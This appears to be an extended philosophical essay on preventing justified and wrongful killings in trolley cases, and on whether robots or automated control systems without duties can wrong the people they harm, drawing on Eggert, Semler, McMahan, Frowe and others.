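On Setiya's view, Five Killings is better than One Killing to Prevent Five. But if someone does kill the sixth person, it matters enormously that the killing saves the other five. So One Killing to Prevent Five must be much better than Failed Prevention, by more than the difference one murder makes. Failed Prevention is surely no worse than Six Killings, since its killer at least meant well. It follows that Five Killings is better than Six Killings by more than the difference one murder makes, even though one murder is the only difference between them.

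Suppose each ordinary murder counts as one unit of badness, so that Five Killings scores 5 and Six Killings scores 6. One Killing to Prevent Five has to score more than 5, and Failed Prevention can't score more than 6. Failure is therefore less than one unit worse than success, even though five more people die.

Chappell has since published the argument as *Preference and Prevention*, in the journal *Free & Equal* (2025). In his summary, *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, he calls Setiya's kind of view "robust" deontology, because it holds that onlookers should want the constraint obeyed, and Ard's kind "quiet", because the constraint applies only to the person who would break it. He thinks his argument refutes the robust view, even if that view merely *permits* onlookers to prefer that the pusher do the right thing. The argument doesn't refute the quiet view,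 but that view implies that everyone else should regret right action.

According to *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, nearly all the deontologists who sent Chappell comments chose the quiet view, with Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as the exceptions. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting because this view seemed so obvious. These responses are some evidence of how common the view is, but the people who comment on a paper are not a random sample of deontologists.

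A robust deontologist could resist Chappell's argument by denying that one ranking of outcomes tells an onlooker what to hope for at every moment. Before the push, the onlooker hopes that the pusher will leave the man alone. Once the man is dead, she strongly hopes that the trolley stops. Chappell puts these hopes on a single scale, and perhaps they don't belong on one. But this reply has a serious drawback, since it means that an ideal spectator who knew everything in advance would still have no stable view about which outcome was best.

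Chappell's own opinion of Anders also faced a problem, raised by a commenter on his post about Ard and Anders. The commenter described six killers who all want to kill for fun, where the sixth, if he succeeds, will happen to make the other five fail. It seems an impartial onlooker should prefer that the sixth succeed. Chappell agreed, and said he wasn't immediately sure how to reconcile this with what he thought deontologists should say when someone deliberately kills one person as a means.

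Quiet deontologists hold that one should hope for the push, and Chappell thinks this view probably commits them to saying that the bystander must keep the drink to herself. But someone can have a duty to work against an outcome she hopes for. A defence lawyer who believes her client is guilty may hope that the jury convicts him, and she still owes him her best effort. Another commenter proposed a constraint against letting people die as a means, which would require Ard to stop a push that he wished would succeed. Chappell replied that Ard would then be sorry to find himself close enough to help. That attitude is unattractive, but it doesn't show that Ard has no duty to stop the push.

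### Where the disagreement stands

Segev leaves the puzzle open. We could keep believing that there is a reason to prevent wrongs that have the best results, either without a theory to explain it or while looking for one that nobody has yet considered. We could accept the unsettling conclusion that there is no such reason. Or we could give up constraints, so that every real wrong is wrong because of its bad consequences and the reason to prevent it is obvious. Chappell gives up constraints in his basic theory but would keep rules against killing in practice, because people who think a murder would do good are usually mistaken. Segev's puzzle is a reason to give up constraints, but a serious objection is that doing so implies that the push was right in the first place.

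The answer also matters to the law. In 1884 an English court rejected a defence of necessity from Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy and eaten him to stay alive. Segev argues that if there is no reason to prevent optimific wrongs as such, a law that aims at prevention rather than retribution has no reason to deny the defence when a killing makes the result better overall. Such a law would even have some reason to punish a person who stepped in to save the victim. Most people would find it shocking to punish someone for saving the man on the bridge by offering a drink.

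The table compares what these authors' arguments imply for the bystander. Setiya's and Chappell's entries concern what she should want rather than what she should do. A dash means the author's argument doesn't imply an answer under that heading.

| Author | She may | She must | She must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segev | — | Prevent the push, if intuition is right | Prevent the push, if the standard theories are right |
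| Mogensen | Let the push happen | — | — |
| Sinclair | Leave such wrongs unprevented, in general | — | Stand aside, in key cases, because the outcome will be better |
| Ferzan | Stop the push, or move a man already on the tracks | — | — |
| Lohmar | — | Prevent the push by innocent means | Prevent it by committing the same kind of wrong |
| Setiya | — | — | Want the push to happen |
| Chappell | — | Prefer that the push succeed, if it really would turn out for the best | — |

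## A robot on the bridge: what a victim can claim when a machine does the harm

In this version of the case, a robot replaces the pusher on the bridge. The trolley is still heading for five people, and the man at the railing will still die if he goes over and stops it. The robot is about to tip him over, and the bystander has an off switch within reach instead of a drink to offer.

Linda Eggert considers this substitution in *Autonomised Harming* (2023), a paper on how far the morality of harming, which philosophers developed with people in mind, applies to machines. She calls harming *autonomised* when an algorithm rather than a person determines whether to harm someone, and whom. Her main examples are driverless cars and autonomous weapons, and she mostly asks whether people may delegate such choices. She doesn't discuss bystanders, but a bystander deciding whether to stop the robot needs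 to know what, if anything, is wrong with its push, and Eggert shows that this is surprisingly hard to say.

The difficulty comes from three claims that each look harmless:

1. The man has a right not to be killed.
2. Violating a right means breaching the duty that goes with it.
3. The robot has no duties.

Together they imply that the robot doesn't violate the victim's rights when it throws him off the bridge. Eggert calls this problem "Agency Without Duties". To have duties, a being must be able to recognise that others have rights and act accordingly, which small children and animals can't do. The robot can't either, but its builders have made it able to act with a good deal of independence, which in adult humans normally comes with duties.

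### Three ways out

One response is to accept the result and say the man had bad luck, like someone struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert finds this inadequate. If the wind sets a trolley rolling and it runs over an innocent person, nobody has wronged her. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car doesn't seem to be in quite that position, though he isn't in the same position as a reckless driver's victim either. Eggert also wants the harm to have moral consequences afterwards. People who violate rights typically owe compensation, and sometimes deserve punishment.

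The point about compensation is weaker than it looks, because Eggert argues later in the same paper that people can owe compensation without being morally responsible, for example because they caused the harm or benefited from an injustice. She says that a wronged person's claim to compensation is stronger than an unlucky person's, other things being equal, but the dispute is over whether the robot's victim was wronged. That leaves the intuition that lightning is the wrong comparison, and some of its force may come from the thought that somebody built the robot.

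Another response is to give up the second claim. Thomson, who devised the Henry Fonda example, thought that something could violate a right without being a responsible agent. In one of her cases, you are lying on a deck chair when the wind blows a fat man off the cliff above you. He will land on you and kill you, though he will survive, unless you move your awning. Moving it will send him onto the rocks and kill him. Thomson thinks you may move it because the man, though not at fault, is about to violate your right not to be killed, and so he lacks a right that you not kill him.

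In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), Jeff McMahan objects that a man falling through the air cannot violate anyone's rights. On Thomson's own account, for one person to have a right is for others to be under a moral constraint. Nothing can morally constrain a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right, and the falling man is no more able to comply with a constraint than they are. Michael Otsuka makes the same comparison with "a chunk of granite". As Ross (2020) explains in a doctoral thesis on the moral status of animals, Otsuka and McMahan conclude that you may not kill the falling man to save yourself. Most people find that conclusion very hard to accept. This is some reason to look for another basis for permitting the killing, but not a reason to think that objects have duties.

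Eggert sees the appeal of applying Thomson's view to machines, since it would let victims say that their rights had been violated. But she suspects that it can't work without a new category of moral agent, one that can violate duties but not meaningfully fulfil them.

Even if Thomson were right, the robot's violation of the man's right would help to explain why the bystander *may* stop the robot, but it wouldn't show that the man has a right to her help. Thomson used the Fonda example to deny that a person in need automatically has such a right.

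The remaining response is to build robots that act as if they had duties. John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Mahi Hardalupas adapted this into a "moral room", whose occupant looks up moral decisions. A robot built this way could have a rule against throwing people off bridges.

Eggert objects that following such a rule isn't the same as complying with a duty. A moral agent can perceive that a situation raises a moral issue, reason about it even when it is unlike anything she has met before, and care about getting it right. Eggert calls this "moral receptiveness". She thinks its importance varies with the decision, so that it matters in sentencing criminals but hardly at all in sorting recycling.

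The man at the railing might reasonably care more about whether the robot pushes him than about why it holds back. A simpler problem, which Eggert doesn't raise, is that imitation duties don't help him once the robot breaks its rules. If it pushes him anyway, it has departed from a specification, as a stuck thermostat does, which may be evidence of bad engineering but doesn't breach any duty the robot owed him.

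### Could a robot have duties after all?

One could also reject the third claim. Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) starts with a case in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy has done wrong depends partly on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler asks what to say if Tommy is an AI system.

Her answer doesn't depend on whether machines have experiences, because she argues that a being can be a moral agent without consciousness. She also distinguishes a *deontic* moral agent, which can act wrongly, from a *responsible* moral agent, which can also be held responsible for what it does. A being that is only a deontic agent can do wrong without being responsible for it, which comes close to the category that Eggert thought Thomson's view would need.

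But Semler doesn't think that existing AI systems belong in either group. She examines large language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour over other behaviour. She argues that they lack mental states, and so can't act intentionally, on either of two leading views of the mind. On one view, having a mind requires inner states that represent the world. On the other, it is enough that we can interpret something's behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. She also finds that the systems have only minimal levels of the moral competence that agency requires.

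AI systems have become considerably more capable since her thesis of January 2025. This is a reason to re-examine its conclusions that depend on what systems can do, especially those about moral competence. But better performance wouldn't by itself show that a system has the right kind of inner states.

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, is more willing to call machines moral agents. He argues that we should judge moral agency by how a thing functions. Requiring particular inner states raises the problem of other minds, because we can't observe those states in other people either. He expects there may be cases where a machine is responsible for what happened and no human is, even if nobody can punish the machine.

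Semler and Tollon agree that consciousness isn't required, and Semler calls her own approach functionalist, so much of their disagreement is about which capacities are needed and whether machines have them. If Tollon is right about some robot, then its push may be a wrong, and the bystander faces the same problem as when the pusher was human. The rest of the argument follows Eggert in assuming that the robot on the bridge has no duties, which Semler's findings suggest.

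### When the wrong disappears

Eggert raises a second problem, which she calls "Perverting Permissibility". Part of what makes the human pusher's act wrong seems to concern the pusher himself, who treats another person as a tool. The difference between doing and allowing harm may also depend partly on the agent. A falling branch hurts as much as a stranger's fist, but Eggert thinks hitting someone is worse than failing to catch the branch, partly because of what it shows about the person who does it.

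If the push is wrong *only* because of such facts about the agent, and those facts don't apply to a robot, then nothing seems to be wrong with the robot's push. A person could then make a forbidden act permissible by handing it to a machine. Eggert is uncomfortable both with allowing the owner to station the robot on the bridge and with forbidding it. If the robot may push the man, it is hard to see why its owner may not station it there. But it is also hard to see why the owner may have a robot push the man when he may not do so himself.

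She leaves the problem open but suggests starting from the people a machine might harm. For instance, a designer could give a weapon a rule against killing civilians, because civilians have rights not to be harmed, whatever one thinks about a weapon's intentions.

Some of the paradox comes from the word "permissible". Eggert sets aside what it means for an act to be permissible *for* a robot, but the bystander can't. A rock isn't forbidden to fall on someone, because rocks can't have duties, but that doesn't give the rock moral permission to fall or mean that people should let it. The robot has no duties either, so it can't be criticised for breaching one, but that doesn't settle whether anybody should prevent the push.

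Eggert also claims only that *at least part* of the wrong of using someone concerns the agent. Another part may concern the victim, whose body belongs to him. Ferzan's argument that the five have no right to use the man as a shield is about the victim in this way. It doesn't depend on the pusher's character, so it applies equally well if a machine puts the man in the trolley's path.

### Two reasons to step in

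Eggert does not say what this means for the bystander, so what follows is an inference from her arguments. A bystander might have to stop somebody from being pushed off a bridge for two different reasons. One is that the push is wrong, and people should prevent wrongs. The other is that the victim has a claim on the bystander to protect him from serious harm when she can easily do so. When the pusher is human, both reasons may apply, so it is difficult to tell which one explains the bystander's duty.

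The robot case separates the wrongness of the act from the danger to the victim. In the first version there is no trolley and there are no five people to save. A robot is about to tip a man off a high bridge, and nobody will gain from his death. If the only reason to intervene were the wrongness of the act, that reason would weaken or vanish once the bystander learned that the pusher was a machine, and she could take her hand off the switch. That is very hard to believe, because the man is in exactly as much danger as before and saving him takes no more effort.

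The bystander must press the switch because the victim has a claim to be protected. The duty of rescue does not depend on whether the source of the danger has duties.

The bystander is also more likely to know the facts on which the man's claim depends, because she can see that he is going over the railing. Eggert compares a bomber who attacks a weapons factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, with one who attacks civilians to terrorise the rest. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians, it may have been aiming at the factory, it may have malfunctioned, or a hacker may have directed it at the civilians, with the factory's destruction as a side effect. Without knowing which, Eggert says, we lack information we need to judge the deaths. Similarly, the robot on the bridge may be carrying out a plan, obeying an intruder or malfunctioning, and if the bystander's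 duty depended on whether the push would be a wrong, she would have to find out which before acting.

### Wolves, sheep and hikers

Philosophers argued about this question in the case of predators before people worried about robots. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights*, held that mammals above about a year old have a right not to be killed. Critics replied that people would then have to protect sheep from wolves. Mark Sagoff illustrated the absurdity by proposing heated dens for cold animals and birdhouses stocked with soybean protein that looks and smells like worms.

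Regan answered that wolves are not moral agents, so they have no duties and cannot violate a sheep's rights. People must help the victims of rights violations, but a sheep attacked by a wolf isn't one, so nobody owes it help on that ground. The same reasoning would let the bystander ignore the robot.

Jamieson (1990), in *Rights, Justice, and Duties to Provide Assistance*, replied that people owe help to others endangered by things that aren't moral agents. The course notes *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan's Rights Theory* give avalanches, falling trees and grizzly bears as examples. If a boulder is rolling towards a hiker who hasn't seen it, a passer-by ought to shout, even though the boulder violates no rights.

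Regan largely conceded this. In the preface to a later edition he accepted that we should warn the hiker and save a child from a wolf, but he based these duties on beneficence, the general duty to do good to others, rather than on justice. He still thought we should not step in to save the sheep. Wild animals, he said, are competent to manage their own lives, and we honour that competence by letting them be, whereas a child needs our help to survive.

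This new explanation doesn't work well. Simmons (2009), in *Animals, Predators, the Right to Life, and the Duty to Save Lives*, points out that most human adults are competent too, and we should still save them from a bear. Letting a wolf eat a sheep also doesn't seem to honour the sheep's competence. Simmons thinks the better reason to leave wild prey alone is ecological. If people stopped predators from hunting, the predators would starve, the prey would multiply and strip the vegetation, and other species would suffer. Saving people, pets and farm animals from predators has no such effect, so he thinks we should generally save them.

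Simmons may be too confident about what would follow from small interventions, since saving one sheep from one wolf won't destroy an ecosystem. But he is right to base the exception on the effects of intervening. If a bystander may leave the sheep to the wolf, it is because of how saving it would affect others, not because the wolf is innocent.

Regan's theory also has a problem with what rescuers may do to the source of the danger. Ross describes a man, Peter, whom a bear is about to kill, and a passer-by with a rifle and no other way to save him. According to Regan, the bear has a right not to be killed, and it isn't violating anyone's rights. Saving Peter is therefore a matter of beneficence, but justice requires sparing the bear, and Regan insists that justice comes first. On this theory, the passer-by must let Peter die. Ross argues that under it Peter may not even shoot the bear himself,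 though Regan plainly thought he could.

In *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (2012), Ebert and Machan likewise conclude that Regan's theory sometimes implies a duty not to help people in danger. They say Regan could avoid this by accepting that beings without duties can violate rights, but predation would then be a matter of rights again. The wolf would be violating the sheep's rights, and Regan would lose his answer to Sagoff.

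Ross considers a way of justifying Peter's self-defence without accusing the bear of anything. The justification depends on whether the person under attack has done anything to make himself *liable* to be killed, meaning that he loses his protection against it, rather than on whether the attacker is violating a right. Peter hasn't made himself liable, so he may defend himself. Ross doubts that this can save Regan's view, and one obvious worry is that the bear hasn't made itself liable either.

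That worry doesn't arise with the robot if it has no rights to lose, and the man at the railing has done nothing to lose his protection. Tollon thinks machines may conceivably deserve moral concern in future, and if they come to have rights, stopping one could raise the problem of the bear. For now, a machine isn't a member of the moral community, so it has no duties to breach, but rescue is easier to justify because the machine has no rights that a rescuer could violate.

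### One danger from four sources

Suppose a hiker is sitting on a mountain path with headphones on, and something is about to kill him. A passer-by can pull him clear in time without any risk to herself. In different versions of the case, the danger is a falling rock, a wolf, a murderer with a knife, or a robot that clears the path and has not detected him.

She has to pull him clear in all four versions, and she doesn't need a theory of agency to know that. The differences between the versions start to matter if she can save him only by using force on whatever is threatening him.

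| Source of the danger | Does it breach a duty to the hiker? | Does he have a claim on the passer-by? | What counts against using force on the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Wolf | No | Yes | The wolf's interests, and its rights if Regan is correct |
| Murderer | Yes | Yes | Only that she may not use more force than she needs |
| Robot | No, unless machines can have duties | Yes | Nothing owed to the robot, though its owner or users may have claims |

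The murderer has the weakest grounds for complaint, because he is responsible for the attack and could stop. So agency matters a good deal to what the passer-by may do to the attacker and, later, to whether anyone deserves punishment, but it doesn't affect whether the hiker may expect her help.

The duty in the murderer's case might be stronger than the other three, but Segev's comparison between an attack and a slightly worse accident suggests that it can't be much stronger. If the rock threatens one hiker and the robot another, and the bystander can reach only one of them, wrongness gives her no reason to save one rather than the other. She could toss a coin, and neither hiker could complain that she had taken his danger less seriously because of its source.

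The bridge case is harder once the trolley and the five people are back in it, because the five will survive only if the man dies. When a human pushes him, the wrongness of the push is the obvious candidate for a reason that outweighs the four additional lives. That reason is unavailable when a robot pushes him, because all six people are then in danger from machines, which cannot breach a duty. A bystander who was relying on the wrongness of the push should now count lives and leave the switch alone.

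The man's claim to protection doesn't settle the matter by itself either, since each of the five has one too. Under Ferzan's point about the man's body, the bystander may still stop the robot. Sinclair's objection to holding back because the man is useful would go further than this permission. It concerns the bystander's own reasons, so it applies whether a person or a machine does the pushing. Sinclair's other argument, about acquiescing in somebody's wrongful harm, doesn't apply if nobody is acting wrongfully.

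Readers can use the robot case to examine their reaction to the original one. If they are just as sure that the bystander must stop the robot, the pusher's wrongdoing probably mattered little to their original judgment. If they are less sure, they were probably relying on that wrongdoing, and they may come to see the robot's victim as in the same position as the man already on the tracks, whom Mogensen thinks a bystander may leave there.

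### The people behind the machine

Real robots have designers, owners and operators, so the natural reply to Eggert is that one of these people violates the man's right. She raises this reply herself and accepts that it will often be correct, but she thinks a machine may sometimes act so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a human breach of duty.

How well the reply works depends on what the people did. If somebody sent the robot to kill the man, the reply is a complete answer. The robot is then a weapon, and the bystander who switches it off is preventing a murder, just as she would by throwing away a poisoned cake sent by post. The murderer has already acted, but the murder isn't complete until the victim dies.

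The same goes for a designer who deliberately programmed the robot to throw one person off a bridge whenever that would save five. He has arranged in advance to do what the human pusher does on the spot. It would be odd if he could escape the constraint against pushing people just because he was absent when the robot acted. This considerably weakens the argument of "Perverting Permissibility", because in such cases the facts about the agent still exist, as facts about the designer.

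Carelessness is a less clear case. Eggert describes a view on which a person who activates a machine is reckless if she knew it might cause harm that it shouldn't, and may be negligent if she didn't know. Suppose that a company put the robot on the bridge last spring without proper testing. The company has wronged the people it exposed to danger, and it will bear serious responsibility if the robot kills the man. But it has already made the careless decision, so a bystander who presses a switch now can prevent only the result. If her reason to intervene had to be the prevention of a wrong act, it would depend on whether the wrong was still going on, which is debatable.

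The reply fails when everyone took reasonable care and the robot did something nobody could have foreseen, and the three claims then conflict again. Such cases may be rarer than the literature on "responsibility gaps" suggests. Some philosophers think we can always find human responsibility if we look far enough. Others compare AI systems to institutions, whose harms also result from many people's choices. Eggert worries that both views underestimate how independently AI systems act. She adds that this independence is a matter of degree, so the same system may do some things on its own and others under human control.

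Eggert and Semler also suggest a different kind of human wrong that would occur in all these cases. Eggert argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. Semler argues that delegating such decisions to AI systems is wrong even when the results are reliable and accurate, because it turns what should have been a moral action into mere behaviour. If these arguments are right, whoever left the decision about the man to a robot has done something wrong, no matter how carefully they tested the robot.

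This still wouldn't give the bystander a reason to stop the push in particular. The wrong that Eggert and Semler describe happens when someone hands the decision to the robot, so it would have happened even if the robot had decided not to push the man. The bystander's reason to press the switch is that the man is about to die, which is a different and more urgent complaint.

The people behind the robot also usually have a stronger duty than the bystander to stop it. They put it there, as the MBTA had put the escalator at Davis, and they are more likely to know how to halt it safely. The bystander can leave it to the operator if he is already reaching for the switch. Otherwise, the man can blame them both for not pressing it.

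## A control system that diverts a trolley: when stopping it would be wrong

A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the main line. An automatic control system has detected them and is about to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one trapped man. A passer-by is standing next to a lever that blocks the switch. If she pulls it, the trolley will stay on the main line.

Like the robot on the bridge, the system has no duties and is about to cause one man's death while saving five people. But most people think the passer-by should leave this machine alone. The trolley would still turn and save the five if the man on the side track weren't there, whereas the man on the bridge saves them only by being hit. Most people therefore don't regard the diversion as an optimific wrong, or as any kind of wrong. That makes it the clearest example of a *wrong-to-prevent case*, in which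 an act does harm but stopping it would be wrong.

### May it divert, or must it?

The usual defence of turning the trolley is a *lesser-evil justification*. McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, stresses that saving more lives than are lost is not enough. The harm averted must be substantially greater than the harm done, and it must be impossible to avert without harming innocent people. The man on the side track has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, but saving the five overrides that right. Strictly speaking, only a person can have a justification, so calling the system's diversion justified means that a person who turned the trolley in its place would be justified, and that the railway that installed the system is too.

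Most philosophers who reject consequentialism think that a person at the switch may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that the person ordinarily must turn it. Frowe treats such cases as rescues. A person has to rescue others unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from her or violate somebody's rights. Turning the trolley takes little effort, and on Frowe's view it doesn't violate the man's right, because the right is overridden. So the duty of rescue applies, even though this rescue kills someone.

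Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, reply that Frowe assumes the reasons for and against turning the trolley can be compared precisely. She allows that a person may do either when these reasons balance exactly. Such ties would be rare, and a small addition, such as saving a sixth person's leg along with the five lives, would break them. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think the reasons balance only roughly. Someone choosing between two otherwise identical law firms should take the one that pays slightly more. But if she is torn between a career in law and one in philosophy, a slightly higher salary at the law firm won't settle the matter. They think choosing between saving lives and respecting a right not to be killed is more like choosing between careers, so even a sixth life need not be decisive.

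They illustrate this with a simple model. If saving *N* lives is enough to make it permissible to override one person's right, then saving more than *M* × *N* lives makes it a duty, where *M* is greater than 1. Suppose *M* is 5. For turning a trolley, *N* might be 3, so a person at the switch could choose either way when between 3 and 15 lives were at stake. Pushing a man off a bridge overrides a more stringent right, so *N* might be 100, and the optional range would run from 100 to 500. Nobody can measure these numbers, but the model shows how turning a trolley could be optional in more than a few unusual cases. *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023), a chapter in a book that Hallvard Lillehammer edited, also defends the optional view against Frowe.

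Other defences of the optional view concern the person at the switch. Some philosophers say that turning the trolley would make her a killer, and that nobody can demand this of her. Walen (2021), in *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology*, says that she has a claim not to have to act as a tool responding to the balance of other people's claims. Neither defence applies easily to a control system. The system is a tool, and no person has to turn the trolley and kill someone, although the engineers who wrote the rule made a similar choice. So when a machine does the switching, the optional view depends mainly on rough balance.

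Who owns the control system also matters. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares a bystander at the switch with the trolley's driver. A driver who doesn't steer away from the five kills them, while a bystander who leaves the switch alone only lets them die. Kamm suggests that this might explain why the driver would have a duty to turn the trolley, while the bystander would only be permitted to. Thomson went further in 2008 and concluded that a bystander may not turn it, though the driver may. The control system belongs to the railway whose trolley is about to kill the five, so its position is close to the driver's, and even Thomson's later view seems to allow the diversion.

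Kamm thinks even a driver may not save the five by toppling a man from a bridge to stop the trolley, or by setting off a bomb if a piece of it would kill someone standing nearby. If a control system did either of these things, the passer-by couldn't assume that the harm was justified just because the system saved more people than it killed.

### The man on the side track

Suppose the trapped man has a remote control that can block the switch. McMahan discusses the trapped man's position using a wartime case. A bomber crew is about to destroy a military target, which is the only way to save 100 innocent civilians. Debris from the explosion will fall across a border and kill five villagers in a neutral country. The crew's action is justified, but the villagers have an anti-aircraft gun that they could use to stop the crew.

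McMahan once argued that the villagers may shoot the plane down. He now thinks they probably may not, though he doesn't regard his arguments as decisive. But he thinks they may jam the bomb doors to save themselves, if that harms nobody on the plane. Similarly, almost everyone agrees that a trapped man doesn't have to turn a trolley towards himself to save five others. If so, it seems he may also block somebody else's attempt to turn it towards him.

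This step is less secure than it looks, because a man who refuses to sacrifice himself leaves the five as they were, while a man who jams the switch stops a rescue that is already under way. McMahan answers that preventing people from being saved is morally closer to letting them die than to killing them. A woman attacked by a murderer may not defend herself with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders, even if she has no other defense. But if she can kill him without hitting anyone else, she may do so even if he is a surgeon who would have saved two patients the next day with operations nobody else can perform. Two innocent people die either way, but their deaths count for less against her when she has only prevented their rescue.

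Unlike anyone in the trolley case, the surgeon is a murderer. The comparison shows that prevented rescues weigh less than killings, but it doesn't show exactly how much less. McMahan accepts that a victim would have to let the justified harm happen if it would save enough people.

In one respect, the man on the side track is in a better position than the villagers. They have two reasons not to shoot down the plane: it would defeat the mission, and it would kill people who still have a right to live. Smashing the control system would kill no operators, so the man has to consider only the five. On McMahan's reasoning, five lives are probably too few to require him to submit.

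He also has to consider anyone he might hurt by blocking the system. According to *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, an essay on Frowe's book *Defensive Killing*, Frowe thinks that a victim averting even very serious harm to himself alone may cause a bystander no more than moderate harm. If the man could jam the switch only by electrocuting a track worker, he would have to leave it alone.

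Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, would allow the person threatened by the diversion to do more than block the switch. She thinks he may send the trolley back even after it has turned, although it will then kill the five. They would be no worse off than if nobody had diverted it, and the diversion *infringed* his right not to be harmed. It went against that right but was justified, so it did not *violate* it. Many people will find sending the trolley back harder to accept than blocking the switch, because he would be directing it at five people who were now out of its path. If he may send it back, he may surely block the switch beforehand.

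### A relative

Suppose the man's sister has the remote control. It seems natural that she may defend him if he may defend himself, but McMahan thinks their permissions would have different sources. The man may give some priority to his own life, while his sister's permission would come from the priority people may give to those they are closely related to. McMahan calls this an *associative* permission, and thinks she could conceivably have one even if her brother had no permission to defend himself. He leaves open whether such permissions extend this far, and says it would be hard to tell which relationships are close enough.

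Most people think that a woman may pull her brother out of a river before she helps five strangers. Far fewer would defend her if she took a lifeboat from a crew about to launch it for the five because she needed it to reach her brother. Blocking the switch is closer to taking the lifeboat, because it stops a rescue. The trapped man would also be stopping a rescue, but he can reply that it will kill him, while his sister can only say that it will kill someone she loves. That is a good reason to excuse her if she blocks the switch, but it is a weaker justification than his.

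### A stranger

The passer-by has no relationship with anyone involved. McMahan thinks a neutral third party may not jam the bomb doors, even though the villagers may. The villagers' permission is *agent-relative*, meaning that they alone may act on it. If the bombers had instead lost their right not to be attacked, anyone would be allowed to shoot the plane down, including neutral onlookers and the enemy soldiers whose crimes made the mission necessary. McMahan finds this implausible.

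The objection to blocking the switch is about the five people on the main line, so it applies whether a crew or a computer is about to save them. The passer-by wouldn't wrong the machine by blocking the switch, because it has no right not to be attacked, but that doesn't remove the objection.

The bombers save twenty people for every one they kill, while the control system saves only five. Walen's account of competing claims suggests that this smaller ratio still doesn't permit the passer-by to intervene. Walen thinks that a claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to be saved, but not by much. If it were much stronger, rescuers who would otherwise be free to save people would have to let them die. Five claims to be saved can therefore outweigh one claim not to be killed.

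Suppose, for illustration, that a claim not to be killed counts twice as much as a claim to be saved. For someone deciding whether to turn the trolley, the claims favour turning it by five to two. For the passer-by deciding whether to block the switch, they favour leaving the lever alone by five to one, because she would then be failing to save the man, not killing him, so he has only a claim to be saved against her. If pulling the lever is worse than merely failing to save the five, the margin is greater.

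The dispute between Frowe and her critics matters less to the passer-by while the control system is working. On Frowe's view, she must minimise harm when she can do so with little sacrifice and without violating rights, and here she does that by walking past. On the optional view, a person at the switch may refuse to turn the trolley because turning it means killing someone. The passer-by can't give that reason for stopping the system, because she kills nobody by walking past. If the system broke down, Frowe would require her to turn the trolley herself, while the optional view would let her refuse.

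It is hard to believe that a passer-by with no stake in who survives may prevent a killing she accepts as justified when four more people would die as a result. This counts against the view that the man's right gives everybody, and not only those who might kill him, an equally strong reason to see that he isn't killed. On that view, rough balance might extend to the passer-by, and she might be permitted to block the switch.

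McMahan adds that a third party might be permitted to stop the villagers from jamming the doors, though not by killing them. So the man on the side track may try to block the switch with his remote control, and the passer-by may perhaps take it away from him.

### What remains of his claim

A person whose right is overridden still has the right, unlike someone who has forfeited it. The passer-by therefore owes the man on the side track any rescue that leaves the five safe. If there is time to drag him clear, she must do it, because the trolley will miss the five whether or not he is there. She must also send the trolley down an empty third track if she can. The claims of the five are the only reason his claim doesn't justify blocking the switch.

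Compensation may also be owed after his death. In another of McMahan's cases, a passer-by finds a stranger in a diabetic coma, breaks into an empty house and takes insulin that saves his life. The law requires her to pay the owner for the damage, and many people think she is morally required to as well. McMahan disagrees, because she acted rightly and has already given up her time. He thinks it would be fairer for the diabetic, who benefited, to pay, and fairer still for the money to come from a fund to which everyone contributed.

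In the trolley case, this reasoning implies that the man's family should seek compensation from the five survivors. That sounds harsh, although the five have gained far more than they would give up. The railway seems a better source of compensation. McMahan allows that a person who acts with justification may still owe compensation if her earlier wrongdoing created the emergency, or if her profession gives her a special duty to bear the costs. The first exception would cover a railway whose poor maintenance let the trolley run away.

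### The right to do wrong

The reason given so far for not blocking the switch is that the diversion does good. But sometimes people must not interfere with an act even if it does no good. In his 1981 paper *A Right to Do Wrong*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined a man who wins a lottery, spends everything on racehorses and champagne, and refuses to give anything to a deserving charity. The man acts wrongly, but the money is his, and nobody may take it to make him behave better.

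Course notes from Pomona College distinguish two claims in Waldron's paper. The weaker is that a person *can* have a right not to be interfered with even when he does wrong, and the stronger is that, given the nature of rights, there *must* be rights of this kind. Waldron thought rights protect people's choices in the parts of life that matter most to who they are, such as politics, work and friendship. If rights protected only choices that morality leaves open, they would mostly cover trivial things, such as which shirt to wear.

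*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) disputes this. It argues that people can make significant choices and develop their characters without any right to act wrongly, because some permissible acts are morally better than others. On this view, the intuition that we should leave the lottery winner alone comes from a principle of caution about interfering with other people. That principle would still protect him, but it wouldn't give him a right to choose wrongly.

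A control system has no right to do wrong on either account, because it has no life to shape or character to develop. Burri's *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* (2014) similarly bases rights against interference on a person's capacity to shape her life according to her own ideas of the good. A control system lacks that capacity, so blocking its switch doesn't take it away.

Even people can't defend every choice by appealing to a right to do wrong. The pusher on the bridge can't tell the bystander that killing someone is *his* decision, because another person's life isn't his to take. The same is true of a person at the trolley switch, so if others must let her turn the trolley, it is because turning it is justified.

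But a machine can carry out a choice that *does* belong to somebody. Suppose a man is using an AI system to write a spiteful but lawful letter to his brother, and a stranger who disapproves cuts off the system halfway through. Sending the letter may be wrong, but the stranger has still interfered with a decision that belonged to the man. She breached a duty to him, just as she would have if she had snatched away his pen.

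### Who could complain about the stop?

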